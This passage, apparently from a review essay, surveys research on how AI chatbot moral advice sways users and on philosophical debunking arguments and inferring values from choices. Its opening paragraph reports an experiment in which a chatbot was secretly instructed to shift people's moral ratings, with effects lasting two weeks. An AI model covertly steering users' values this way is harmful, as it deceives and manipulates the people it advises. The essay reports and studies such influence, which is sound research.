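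The effects can last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults rate misdeeds, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with a chatbot. For half of the misdeeds, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the rating. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but the test would have been cleaner if the chatbot had sometimes argued for a more extreme rating.

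### Would users notice a bias?

Users are poor judges of how much advice influences them. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, 80 percent of participants said they would have reached the same judgement without the advice. Yet the judgements they said they would have made alone depended heavily on which advice they had read. They were less confident about others, with only 67 percent thinking that the other participants would have judged the same without the advice.

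Explanations might help, since users can check the reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. The AI recommended the selfish option to 663 people, with sensible reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as the prediction of fortune-telling squirrels. The recommendation alone moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale, and sensible reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted.

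Seeing an AI give bad advice did not protect people either. In an earlier experiment with 490 participants, some first received useless advice from the AI, including a suggestion to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance. They rated the AI as much less trustworthy than other participants did, but its later advice on a dilemma swayed them about as much. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check each piece of advice for obvious faults and accept it if it seems good enough. A biased verdict will usually pass that check, because someone who sees one fluent answer to one wording cannot tell that another wording would have produced the opposite answer.

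*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes a harsher test, modelled on Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people gave wrong answers about line lengths to agree with a group. All the advice in the new study contradicted accepted moral norms, yet an AI that explained its answers swayed the 165 participants about as much as a human majority did.

Many people say they distrust AI on moral questions. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people trusted AI advisers less than human ones who gave identical advice. Participants also trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether human or AI, even after the researchers controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a partial exception. In severe cases, people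 credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency, particularly when it gave utilitarian advice.

Distrust of this kind is a poor defence against bias, because it depends on who is speaking and which moral theory they seem to hold. If a developer corrected an adviser's omission bias and it began recommending that one person be sacrificed for several, users might trust it less whether or not the correction was right. Distrust also seems to do little to reduce an adviser's influence. Participants in another of Landes and colleagues' experiments rated a human philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the same advice swayed them equally whichever name it carried. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 military field study, participants questioned a robot adviser's moral authority, and none mentioned following it blindly. Given Krügel and colleagues' results, such statements are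 weak evidence that participants would judge independently.

People are not very good at recognising AI advice. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two old GPT-3.5 models, then paid new participants to guess which were which. The participants were right 64 percent of the time for one model and 71 percent for the other, and relied on clues such as length, typing errors and the use of "I". In the most troubling dilemmas, such as pushing a man off a footbridge, they agreed more with the AI's answers than with people's. Overall, though, they agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, and they tended to reject answers that used cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save". Garcia and colleagues call the lower agreement an anti-AI bias, but people may instead attribute an answer to a machine because they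 dislike it.

Reluctance to consult an AI may fade once people read what it writes. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used letters to The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Readers, including a small panel of clergy and academics, found GPT-4's replies about as useful as Appiah's. In a second study of 642 people, 72.6 percent of those who saw only the letters would rather have asked a human expert. Among those who saw both replies, 53.2 percent found the human one more useful when the sources were shown, and 46.3 percent did when they were hidden. Part of the drop from 72.6 to 53.2 percent may come from the change of question, since the first group was asked whom they would rather consult, not which reply was more useful. Meincke and colleagues also measured how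 useful the advice seemed, and well-written replies can seem useful even if they all share the same bias.

### One corrected verdict or both framings?

If people accept a recommendation largely because it is a recommendation, a verdict corrected for bias will pass on to them whatever moral choice went into the correction. An adviser could instead show the user both framings and give no verdict. Krügel and colleagues suggest a similar chatbot that gives arguments on both sides, but did not test it.

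Wolff's third study comes closest to testing this question. Each of 361 people received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When both advisers recommended the utilitarian option in a sacrificial dilemma, the odds of choosing it were about eight times as high as when both opposed it. When the advisers disagreed, neither prevailed, and people tended to follow whichever advice they found more helpful. This suggests that an opposing view can weaken the influence of a single recommendation. But Wolff did not measure whether people's judgement improved, and they may have found advice more helpful simply because it was closer to what they already thought.

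Giving two opposing recommendations is also different from describing the same facts in two ways. An adviser can easily and impartially show both framings of the doctor's treatment by saying that out of 100 patients, 90 survive and 10 die. Showing both may not be enough, since seeing both versions of the disease problem did not settle people's choices. A single corrected verdict would end the conflict, but only by choosing one of the two answers for people.

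In the flood case, the adviser could correct the number and then tell the donor how much weight on distant lives would change the decision. Flood relief would save 100 people and the home project 60, so the home project is better only if a distant person counts for less than 0.6 of a neighbour. The donor had been using 0.4 without noticing, and can now defend that figure or give it up. This prevents the factual correction from settling the moral question unnoticed, but it works only when the disagreement is about one or two numbers.

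An experiment could compare the approaches. One group would get a single framing, a second would get a corrected verdict, and a third would get both framings without a verdict. Two weeks later, everyone would judge similar cases in both framings without help. Researchers could count how often people contradicted themselves, and how often those in the second group had adopted the adviser's moral view along with its consistency.

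## Does every correction rest on moral judgements that need checking too?

The circularity problem arises because the standards for correcting a moral judgement are mostly other moral judgements. In 2016 the philosopher Regina Rini used it to object to debunking arguments, in which the reason for distrusting a belief is how people came to hold it. An adviser makes such an argument when it tells a user "you only think this because of the wording".

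Debunking a belief shows that someone holds it for a bad reason, not that it is false. If someone trusts a medicine because of a dream, the medicine may still work. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, explain that people who lose their grounds for a belief this way should suspend judgement rather than switch to the opposite view.

### The track that loops back

Rini's objection is easiest to follow with an example that Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, studied. It uses three versions of the trolley problem:

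- **Standard:** Pressing a button would divert the trolley from five people onto a side track, where it would kill one.
- **Loop:** The side track curves back to the main track. If it were empty, the trolley would come round and kill the five anyway, so they survive only because it hits the one person.
- **Push:** The only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson used Loop in 1985 to challenge the doctrine of double effect. If turning the trolley in Loop is acceptable, then killing someone as a means of saving others can be acceptable. But Liao and colleagues found that people who had just read Push were less willing to permit turning the trolley in Loop than people who had just read Standard. They concluded that intuitions about Loop are poor evidence for or against a moral principle.

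### Rini's regress

Rini thinks this conclusion commits its supporters to an endless series of checks. The steps below follow the 2020 reconstruction by the philosopher Shang Long Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*:

1. Verdicts on Loop change with the case that people read beforehand, and not because they learned something from it.
2. A process that works this way does not track the moral truth, so people should not rely on their verdicts about Loop.
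3. Step 2 assumes that reading order cannot change what is right. According to Rini, people believe this because they reject particular claims, such as "this act is wrong if you read about it first but permissible if you read about it second". Each rejection is itself a moral judgement.
4. These judgements come from a mind much like the one that judged Loop. If the verdicts on Loop are unreliable, these may be too.
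5. A responsible critic must therefore show that the process behind these judgements does track the moral truth.
6. Showing this takes further moral judgements, which brings the critic back to step 4.

Rini argues that if the checking never ends, the critic never has adequate grounds for the conclusion in step 2. Rini raised the same objection against several other debunking arguments, including Tamara Horowitz's 1998 suggestion that intuitions like Quinn's about rescue cases come from how people code outcomes as gains or losses.

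Moral philosophers cannot avoid step 4 by pointing to their training, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects at least as large in philosophers as in other people. Using a second AI system as the checker may not help either, because two language models that learned from much the same writing may have picked up the same distortion.

### Mistakes about who is in pain

Yeo agrees that the argument about Loop needs some claim about morality, but thinks that other debunking arguments can start from ordinary facts. In 2015 the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill argued against trusting moral judgements influenced by sympathy, because sympathy is bad at detecting pain. People attribute less pain to outsiders than to members of their own group. They also sympathise with robots that are treated violently, and a few have risked their lives for them. Similarly, a person who cannot tell whether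 insects feel pain is badly placed to judge whether stepping on them is wrong.

An investigator can discover such mistakes without making a moral judgement. But the mistakes matter to ethics only if pain does, so correcting a moral view this way still relies on a moral premise. For example, learning that robots feel nothing would not correct the view of someone who wants to protect them because cruelty to robots makes people crueller to each other. Still, almost everyone accepts that pain matters, and an adviser can ask whether the user does. If the user does, the adviser can report the mistake without further moral judgements, just as it could when the city official accepted the engineers' estimate of the explosion risk.

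The premise is less secure for other emotions. Yeo notes that O'Neill's argument against judgements based on disgust assumes that badness, unlike disgustingness, does not pass easily from one thing to another. Believers in ritual pollution, who think that touching certain things can make a person impure, might disagree.

### Can the order of reading change what is right?

Yeo's main reply in the Loop case is that people can know that reading order is irrelevant without generalising from particular verdicts. The philosopher Michael Huemer describes "formal intuitions", which limit what a moral theory can look like without implying that anything is good or bad. One example is the rule that "better than" is transitive, so an option that is better than a second one is also better than anything the second one beats. The claim that reading order cannot change what is right seems to be another,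 as does the broader claim that the moral facts about a case cannot change unless some other fact about it changes too.

Rini anticipated this reply and answered that moral truth could depend on order, strange as that seems, because other truths might. For example, "If Ann had gone to the match, she would have seen the goal" and "but if Ann had gone and sat behind a pillar, she would not have seen it" both seem true in that order. In the reverse order, the sentence without the pillar sounds doubtful. If truths about what would have happened can depend on order, Rini suggests, our only grounds for thinking that moral truths do not are our judgements about particular acts.

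Yeo doubts that the example shows this much. Mentioning the pillar may only make listeners think of it, without changing the facts about Ann. Rini admits that this is an open question. Yeo also finds the comparison remote, and suggests looking at subjects more like ethics, such as prudence or chess. In chess, for example, the order in which a student looks at positions does not affect whether a move loses the queen.

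Yeo adds that people do not treat the claim that order is irrelevant like a generalisation. Someone who believes that only pleasure has value may become less sure after considering Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that provides a lifetime of pleasant illusions. But someone who learns that verdicts on Loop depend on reading order rejects the verdicts and remains just as sure that order is irrelevant. This is decent evidence about how people hold the belief, but weaker evidence that it is true, because people also reject counterexamples to dogmas.

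Rini compared the moral critic to someone testing whether a cat can recognise spiders. The tester needs to know which objects are spiders. In Yeo's version, one of two coloured boxes contains a spider and the other a ball of dust, and the tester does not know which is which. The cat always pounces when it thinks it sees a spider, and over many trials it chooses each box about half the time. If nobody has swapped the contents, the tester can conclude that the cat is right only about half the time. In the same way, the error bound for people who contradict themselves does not require knowing which of their judgements are right.

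A sceptic may ask how the tester knows that the contents stayed put. Yeo replies that even young infants expect objects to persist, so this belief may not come from earlier judgements about particular objects, though Yeo does not claim that ethics must work the same way. The comparison gives only limited support. Inborn expectations can be wrong, and while people can check this one every day, when they find things where they left them, no such check exists for moral truth.

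Even so, Yeo's argument is stronger. Reading the trolley cases in a different order changes nothing that happens in them. The order of events can matter morally, though, since a promise made yesterday can change what someone ought to do today. An adviser must therefore be sure that only the presentation has changed before correcting a judgement.

Huemer also claims that abstract intuitions deserve more trust than verdicts on particular cases, because emotion and upbringing are more likely to distort those verdicts. But support for abstract principles can be distorted too. In one of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's two studies, the order in which philosophers saw the cases affected their support for the doctrine of double effect. Formal intuitions can also have startling consequences when combined with other beliefs. For example, the rule about "better than" is one step in Beckstead's argument for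 fanaticism.

### Borrowing steadier judgements

Even if Rini is right that support for the claim about order must come from judgements about particular acts, Yeo replies that these acts need not resemble Loop. A critic could ask whether keeping a promise could be right when someone reads about it first and wrong when they read about it second. Promises involve an earlier commitment and usually no bodily harm, so unreliable verdicts about trolleys give little reason to distrust those about promises.

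The critic could also use judgements that have passed a test, such as verdicts on Push, which hardly change with reading order. In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argued that this fits a pattern in which order affects only judgements of acts that people normally accept, and only when the preceding case proposed an act that people reject. Their own experiment largely confirmed this. Most people reject pushing the man, so verdicts on Push should be stable.

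Such tests can address Rini's worry if it is that the critic's own judgements might have the same flaw as the verdicts on Loop. But the worry may be that those judgements are flawed in some unknown way, which no test could rule out. Yeo considers it unreasonable to demand proof that there are no such flaws, since the same demand would apply to every argument on any subject.

However, the stable verdicts are less useful than Yeo suggests. Someone who took seriously the idea that moral truths can depend on reading order could say that Push is wrong in either order while the right answer in Loop changes. The formal reply is stronger because the general claim that reading order is irrelevant can show that this person is mistaken about Loop, while verdicts on Push cannot.

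### If the checking never ends

Yeo also argues that a debunking argument can work even if the regress continues. One version of this reply treats justification as a quantity that flows between beliefs. Suppose the justification for the claim about order rises by 0.1. That lowers trust in the verdicts on Loop, which lowers trust in similar judgements, including those that support the claim about order. Some of the original gain is therefore lost:

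net gain = 0.1 − 0.1 × D × S × B

D measures how strongly the claim about order weighs against the verdicts on Loop. S measures how strongly doubt about those verdicts spreads to the supporting judgements, and B measures how much the claim depends on that support. Each ranges from 0 to 1. If D is 0.5, S is 0.7 and B is 1, the loss is 0.035 and the net gain is 0.065. The net gain is zero only if all three are 1.

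Yeo follows the effect around the circle once. If the effect keeps going, each round partly reverses the one before. With k = D × S × B, the net gain settles at 0.1/(1 + k), or about 0.074 in this example. More than half of the original gain remains whenever k is below 1.

But nobody knows how to measure D, S or B, and the calculation assumes the first gain of 0.1. Rini objects that the critic never had adequate grounds for claiming that gain, and calculating what happens to it afterwards can't answer that objection.

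Yeo's other version is more convincing. A debunking argument can work by revealing a conflict among a person's own beliefs, so the critic doesn't have to defend every premise. Someone who thinks reading order is irrelevant, but learns that their verdict on Loop depends on it, has to give up either that belief or their trust in the verdict, even if neither has an ultimate foundation. Most people have far better reason to believe that order is irrelevant than to trust their verdict on an imaginary case.

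Yeo compares this to an eye test. Optometrists rely on eyesight to check eyesight, and could never finish proving that theirs is reliable, but nobody concludes that eye tests are useless. Still, a patient could reasonably ignore a drunk optometrist. Yeo tentatively proposes that a debunking argument succeeds when people have enough justification for the judgements it relies on, and more than they have for the judgements it attacks.

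This answers Rini by aiming for less, since removing the conflict makes a person more consistent but does not show that their remaining beliefs are true. Two users may disagree about which belief has more support and so resolve the same conflict in opposite ways. That hardly matters when the conflict is about the order in which cases are read, because almost everyone would give up the same belief. It matters a great deal when people disagree about which features of a case are relevant.

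### Which of two verdicts should go?

Even when everyone agrees that a factor is irrelevant, discovering its influence does not show which verdict is wrong. As the philosopher Peter Königs pointed out in 2020, if people condemn an act when a factor is present and accept it when the factor is absent, their acceptance depends on the factor as much as their condemnation does. For example, a person who permits turning the trolley after reading Standard is as influenced by order as one who forbids it after reading Push.

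Reactions to a well-known study of parole decisions show how easily people overlook the moral judgement behind a correction. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that judges granted parole in about 65 percent of cases after a meal and in almost none just before one. Many commentators concluded that hungry judges are too harsh. Kumar and May point out that the judges may be too lenient after eating. If the right figure is 30 percent, they are too lenient after a meal and too harsh before it. The cause is also uncertain, because critics noticed that prisoners without lawyers tended to have their cases heard just before the breaks.

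Evidence from outside ethics can sometimes favour one verdict. If hungry judges also misremembered the files or confused the names, we would have reason to prefer the decisions they made after eating. No similar evidence favours one reading order over another in the Loop case, since reading Push first does not make people misunderstand the tracks.

Sometimes people hold one of the two verdicts too firmly to give it up. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if people must save a child drowning in front of them, they must also help children starving far away. If people judge the cases differently only because of distance, they could be consistent by denying both duties, but hardly anyone would let the nearby child drown. The argument therefore supports helping the distant children, but it relies on the moral judgement about the nearby child as well as on the experiment.

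### Greene, Berker and the man on the footbridge

Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher, has tried to work out which judgements about the trolley problem are more trustworthy. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the man. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged such dilemmas, and proposed that two processes compete. In their account, a quick emotional reaction produces typical deontological judgements, which treat some acts as wrong even when they have the best results. Slower reasoning produces typical consequentialist judgements, which weigh costs and benefits. Greene and Singer concluded that people should trust the consequentialist judgements more.

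Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, rejects three quick ways of reaching that conclusion:

- **Emotion is unreliable.** This needs its own defence, because many philosophers think that emotions help people see what matters.
- **The emotional reactions are crude shortcuts.** Kahneman and Tversky could usually call a shortcut faulty because they knew the right answer, but here the right answer is what people disagree about.
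- **The reactions evolved for a different world.** The capacity to weigh costs and benefits is a product of evolution too.

The argument Berker takes seriously is that deontological judgements respond to something morally irrelevant, namely whether the harm is "up close and personal". In later work, Greene and colleagues focused on whether the agent applies their own muscular force to the victim. Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, reports Greene's finding that most people reject pushing the man off the bridge, but most accept pulling a switch to drop him onto the tracks through a trapdoor.

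Berker objects that the premise that certain factors are morally irrelevant is itself a moral intuition, and that no brain scan supports it. The argument would be just as strong without any mention of emotion or the brain. Deontologists can make a similar accusation in return, for instance that consequentialist judgements ignore the separateness of persons. To ridicule the idea that more scans would help, Berker imagines scanning people as they decide which factors are relevant, then scanning the people who evaluate those decisions, and so on without end. Rini's regress generalises this problem.

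The objection is decisive against the scans but too strong against experiments in general. Without comparing the push with the trapdoor, nobody would know that such a small change affects so many verdicts. A debunking argument needs both experimental evidence of what people respond to and a moral premise about whether they should respond to it.

It can also be hard to tell what people are responding to. Berker notes that in Greene's later study, participants who weren't sure the push would save the five were more likely to reject it, so part of the disagreement may have been factual. An adviser would need to ask whether a user believes the plan will work before deciding that the user cares too much about physical contact.

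Königs draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the symmetry. After more than four decades, philosophers have not found a convincing principle that fits people's verdicts about trolley cases, and findings like the trapdoor suggest that any principle that fit them would look arbitrary. Königs would therefore disregard intuitions about such cases, including similar ones about self-driving cars. On this view, programmers should start instead from general judgements, such as that killing fewer people is better or that drivers should not shift risks onto cyclists and pedestrians.

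This avoids arbitrarily favouring one verdict on the trolley cases, but, as Königs admits, it does not settle when someone may sacrifice one person to save others. Moving to general principles does not end the disagreement either, because ethicists also dispute whether doing harm is worse than allowing it and whether a victim's age should count.

### Small distortions and large influences

Some debunking arguments target all moral beliefs, or very large groups of them. Kumar and May think these arguments face a dilemma. To succeed, they must identify an influence that is both clearly defective and the main basis for the beliefs, but clearly defective influences tend to have only a small effect on the beliefs, and the influences with a large effect are not clearly defective.

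| Influence | Is it clearly defective? | Is it a main basis for many moral beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and order | Yes | No, most verdicts survive a change |
| Disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell | Yes | No, the average effect is tiny |
| Evolution | No, it may have encouraged fairness and concern for others | Partly, along with culture and experience |
| Quick emotional reactions | Not in general, because experience can train them | Yes, for many beliefs |

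The evidence for the second row is a 2015 analysis in which Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined studies of disgust. They found that disgust had a small effect on moral judgements, but the effect was not significant once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

Evolution looks more threatening, since natural selection rewards survival and reproduction rather than moral insight. Kumar and May answer with the example of a child whose parent punishes her for making the parent angry. She may still learn right from wrong if what makes the parent angry is lying, stealing and hurting people. Similarly, evolution may have pointed people in roughly the right direction if fairness and care for others belong to morality. Kumar and May accept that this reply assumes a rough view of what morality includes, but argue that their opponents must also assume something about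 morality to claim that evolution led people away from it.

Greene has also argued that quick emotional reactions are unreliable for problems that are new to our species, our culture or ourselves. One supposed example is the widespread condemnation of an imaginary brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. Kumar and May reply that such reactions can reflect experience of how incest usually turns out, and cite evidence that most study participants do not believe the act is harmless. They accept that gut feelings are misleading about some problems, but not in general.

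Kumar and May found this dilemma across the arguments they examined, but they accept that an argument could escape it. The dilemma is also less reassuring about individual decisions than about morality as a whole. Kumar and May suggest that framing mostly changes hesitant verdicts about tricky cases, which are the cases people are likely to take to an adviser. Huang's formula describes the same tendency in language models.

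The claim that a process is defective if it depends on an irrelevant factor also needs care. Demaree-Cotton relied on this claim in her earlier work on framing, but rejects it in *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology*. Suppose a commuter misses a train, picks up a newspaper while waiting, and becomes convinced by solid evidence that a local factory mistreats its workers. The commuter would not have formed this belief without missing the train, but there is nothing wrong with how they formed it. An adviser therefore needs to know how a factor affected a judgement, as well as that it did.

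### Treating like cases alike

Kumar and May recommend debunking arguments much narrower than those that attack a large class of beliefs. The critic takes two similar cases that people judge differently, finds the factor that causes the difference, and argues that this factor is irrelevant. Anyone who holds both judgements must then change at least one or find a better reason for judging the cases differently. This method suits psychology because experimenters can seldom identify every cause of a belief but can often change one feature of a case and see whether the judgement changes.

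For example, someone may condemn dog fighting but accept factory farming. If the only reason is that dogs are familiar and farm animals are not, that person should either condemn both or accept both. If they are much surer that dog fighting is wrong than that factory farming is acceptable, they should probably revise their view of factory farming.

The method depends on describing the difference correctly. A person might support preferential hiring for Black applicants but not for white ones. Kumar and May point out that this person may be responding to a history of mistreatment, which is a much more plausible reason than skin colour. A careless adviser might report that the person treats applicants differently because of skin colour, and call this a bias. A swap test that changed only the applicant's race would detect the difference in treatment but not the reason for it.

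Singer's comparison of the drowning child with distant children raises the same difficulty. *Debunking Arguments*, a set of lecture notes, uses a more closely matched pair of cases by the philosopher Frances Kamm. In both, a traveller can save a drowning child by putting $500 into a machine that operates rescue equipment. The child is nearby in one case and far away in the other. Some early research suggested that distance alone affects people's sense of duty. But in 2013 Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann traced the apparent effect to differences that often accompany distance, such as how directly people learn about someone's need and how effective their help would be. Greene replied that some of those differences are morally irrelevant too. Effectiveness is surely relevant, though, so an adviser that attributed the judgement to distance might tell someone to ignore a good reason.

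Rini's regress still applies to narrow arguments, because calling a difference irrelevant is a moral judgement. But that judgement is small enough for a user to inspect. A person can decide whether familiarity should affect how we treat animals without first deciding whether evolution corrupted human morality. Kumar and May, much like Yeo, think such an argument works only if its moral premise is more plausible than the beliefs it challenges.

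### The premises an adviser would need

The table sorts common corrections by the moral premise they require.

| Correction | What the adviser must find out | Moral premise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting that rewording or reordering changed a verdict | The facts stayed the same and the user learned nothing relevant | Presentation alone cannot change what is right (formal) |
| Correcting a mistake about a risk or about who is in pain | The user's factual belief is wrong | The fact matters morally (substantive, but the user usually agrees) |
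| Objecting that a trait such as race or distance changed a verdict | The trait itself made the difference, not something that goes with it | The trait should not count in this case (substantive, and sometimes disputed) |
| Saying which of two conflicting verdicts to give up | Whether either verdict also rests on a mistake of fact or reasoning | One verdict deserves more trust (usually substantive) |
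| Dismissing a whole kind of intuition, such as reluctance to do harm | What people with this intuition are actually responding to | What they respond to does not matter (substantive and highly disputed) |

An adviser could make the first correction for almost anyone. For the other corrections, it would have to take its premise from the user, the developer or some other group. The user's choices will not be enough to establish the premise, because the same choices can fit different combinations of values and biases. The adviser could state its premise and ask whether the user accepts it. A user who rejects pushing the man but accepts the trapdoor might agree that muscular force is morally irrelevant, and then reconsider both verdicts. If the user thinks muscular force matters, the adviser can ask why, but it cannot call the pair of verdicts a mistake without taking a side.

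## Can values be told apart from biases by observing choices?

People's choices reflect their biases as well as their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour can separate the two without further assumptions. This limits inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers the goal behind it. Social networks do something similar when they use people's past choices to decide what to show them next. A developer who lets an adviser learn the user's values from what the user does, to avoid picking moral premises for it, would still need assumptions to tell those values from biases.

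### A one-line proof

The argument uses three terms. A policy is a list of what a person would do in every situation, including those that never come up. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the person values it. A planner turns a reward function into a policy. It covers everything between a person's values and their actions, such as reasoning skill, false beliefs and biases. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then p(R) = π.

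The observer has to split the person's policy into a planner and a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy, and so can predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing more by watching for longer.

Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Every possible set of values is therefore compatible with everything the person does.

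That planner predicts every action correctly, so the behaviour cannot rule it out, even though it is hard to believe that anyone's actions have nothing to do with their values. Armstrong and Mindermann see the theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

### Five explanations of the same choices

Suppose a person facing the disease problem takes the sure option when told how many people will be saved, and the gamble when told how many will die. The table gives five ways to split that policy. Each pair of numbers gives the reward for the sure option, then the reward for the gamble.

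| Explanation | Rewards, "saved" wording | Rewards, "die" wording | Planner | What a helpful adviser would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values lives and prefers the sure option, but talk of deaths is misleading | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Picks the better option under "saved" and the worse one under "die" | Recommend the sure option both times |
| Values lives and prefers the gamble, but talk of saving is misleading | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Picks the worse option under "saved" and the better one under "die" | Recommend the gamble both times |
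| Values the wording itself | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always picks the better option | Leave both choices alone |
| Always acts against their own values | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Always picks the worse option | Reverse both choices |
| Values neither option | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Picks the sure option under "saved" and the gamble under "die", whatever the rewards | Recommend nothing |

All five explanations predict the same choices but lead to different advice. Observing more choices would not show which is correct. Suppose the person sees both wordings side by side and takes the sure option. Under the first explanation, seeing both wordings removed the bias. Under the third, the person values the sure option whenever a question mentions saving lives, even if it also mentions deaths.

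Most people would reject the third explanation, because hardly anyone cares how a question is phrased when 600 lives are at stake. They are almost certainly right, but they are relying on a belief about what people value, and the choices themselves are not evidence for it. Rejecting the third explanation still leaves the first two, which support opposite programmes.

An adviser that guesses a person's values wrong may choose badly for them. The regret of a decision is how far it falls short of the best one, measured by the person's real reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever an adviser does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. With two options, the largest possible regret is 2, from choosing an option worth −1 over one worth 1. An adviser that always picks the sure option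 risks the full 2. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in the worst case, and no strategy can guarantee less. The bound doesn't measure how likely the worst case is.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Many theories fit any set of scientific observations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether it would help here. They measured the complexity of a split by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out, and found that three absurd splits are among the simplest:

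- **Indifferent:** the person values nothing, and the planner always returns the observed policy.
- **Perfectly rational:** the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- **Perfectly anti-rational:** the person gets −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

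A program that writes out any of these needs the policy and a few extra lines. No split can be much shorter, because every split must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner aim for the lowest reward instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer.

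Armstrong and Mindermann prove some of these results more rigorously than others. They fully prove Theorem 1 and the claim that the three absurd splits fit any policy. They first state the simplicity results semi-formally, for any "reasonable" programming language, and then prove them for languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, need only short programs. They leave it to intuition how short these programs must be. Some restriction on the language is necessary, because someone could invent one that abbreviates the correct split to "0".

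They also conjecture that any split people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that a sensible split has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is true, Occam's razor favours the absurd splits. Even if it is false, the sensible split only ties with them, so the razor cannot pick it out.

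### Why not ask the person?

Asking people whether the wording misled them doesn't solve the problem, because speech is behaviour too, and the policy already includes everything a person would say. Suppose someone says, "I really prefer the sure option, and the talk of deaths confused me." Under the first explanation in the table, this is a sincere report, but under the third it could be just something the person likes to say, perhaps because it sounds sensible.

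To choose between these readings, an observer needs a normative assumption, which Armstrong defines in a blog post, *Normative assumptions*, as one that can distinguish between two splits even though they produce the same policy. One example is the assumption that people's statements of regret are accurate. This usually seems reasonable, but Armstrong notes that people sometimes lie, mislead or leave things out. They can also be sincerely wrong about what influenced them, as many of Krügel and colleagues' participants were about ChatGPT's advice.

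What people say about their own rationality can also depend on how they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values shift with the order of the questions, and that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. An adviser that relied on a user's account of their biases might therefore have to correct that account for bias.

People nevertheless agree about a great deal. An earlier post, also called *Normative assumptions*, points out that almost everyone regards the influence of irrelevant numbers on prices as a bias rather than a human value. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. An adviser could adopt the same assumptions. Its users would probably accept them about irrelevant numbers, but less readily where people disagree about what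 counts as a mistake, as with omission bias.

Looking inside the person's head might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. The two motives give exactly opposite rewards in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code and see whether it estimated the odds or assessed Bob's behaviour. But they would have to trust that a variable labelled "chance of winning" meant that, and the human brain has no such labels.

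### Specifying the biases in advance

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had already built a model that allowed for false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 once the 30 days are up. One formula for this tendency divides a reward d days away by 1 + d. Today, the $100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.2, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.4, so the formula favours the $110. After 30 days, they are worth 100 and 110/2 = 55, so it favours the $100.

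The model infers preferences from the routes that imaginary people take to lunch. One person heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. The model can explain the first walk as giving in to temptation and the second as planning around it. In a further test, someone ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The model gave a 59 percent probability that this person preferred the café, whereas a version that did not allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54 percent judged that the person preferred the café.

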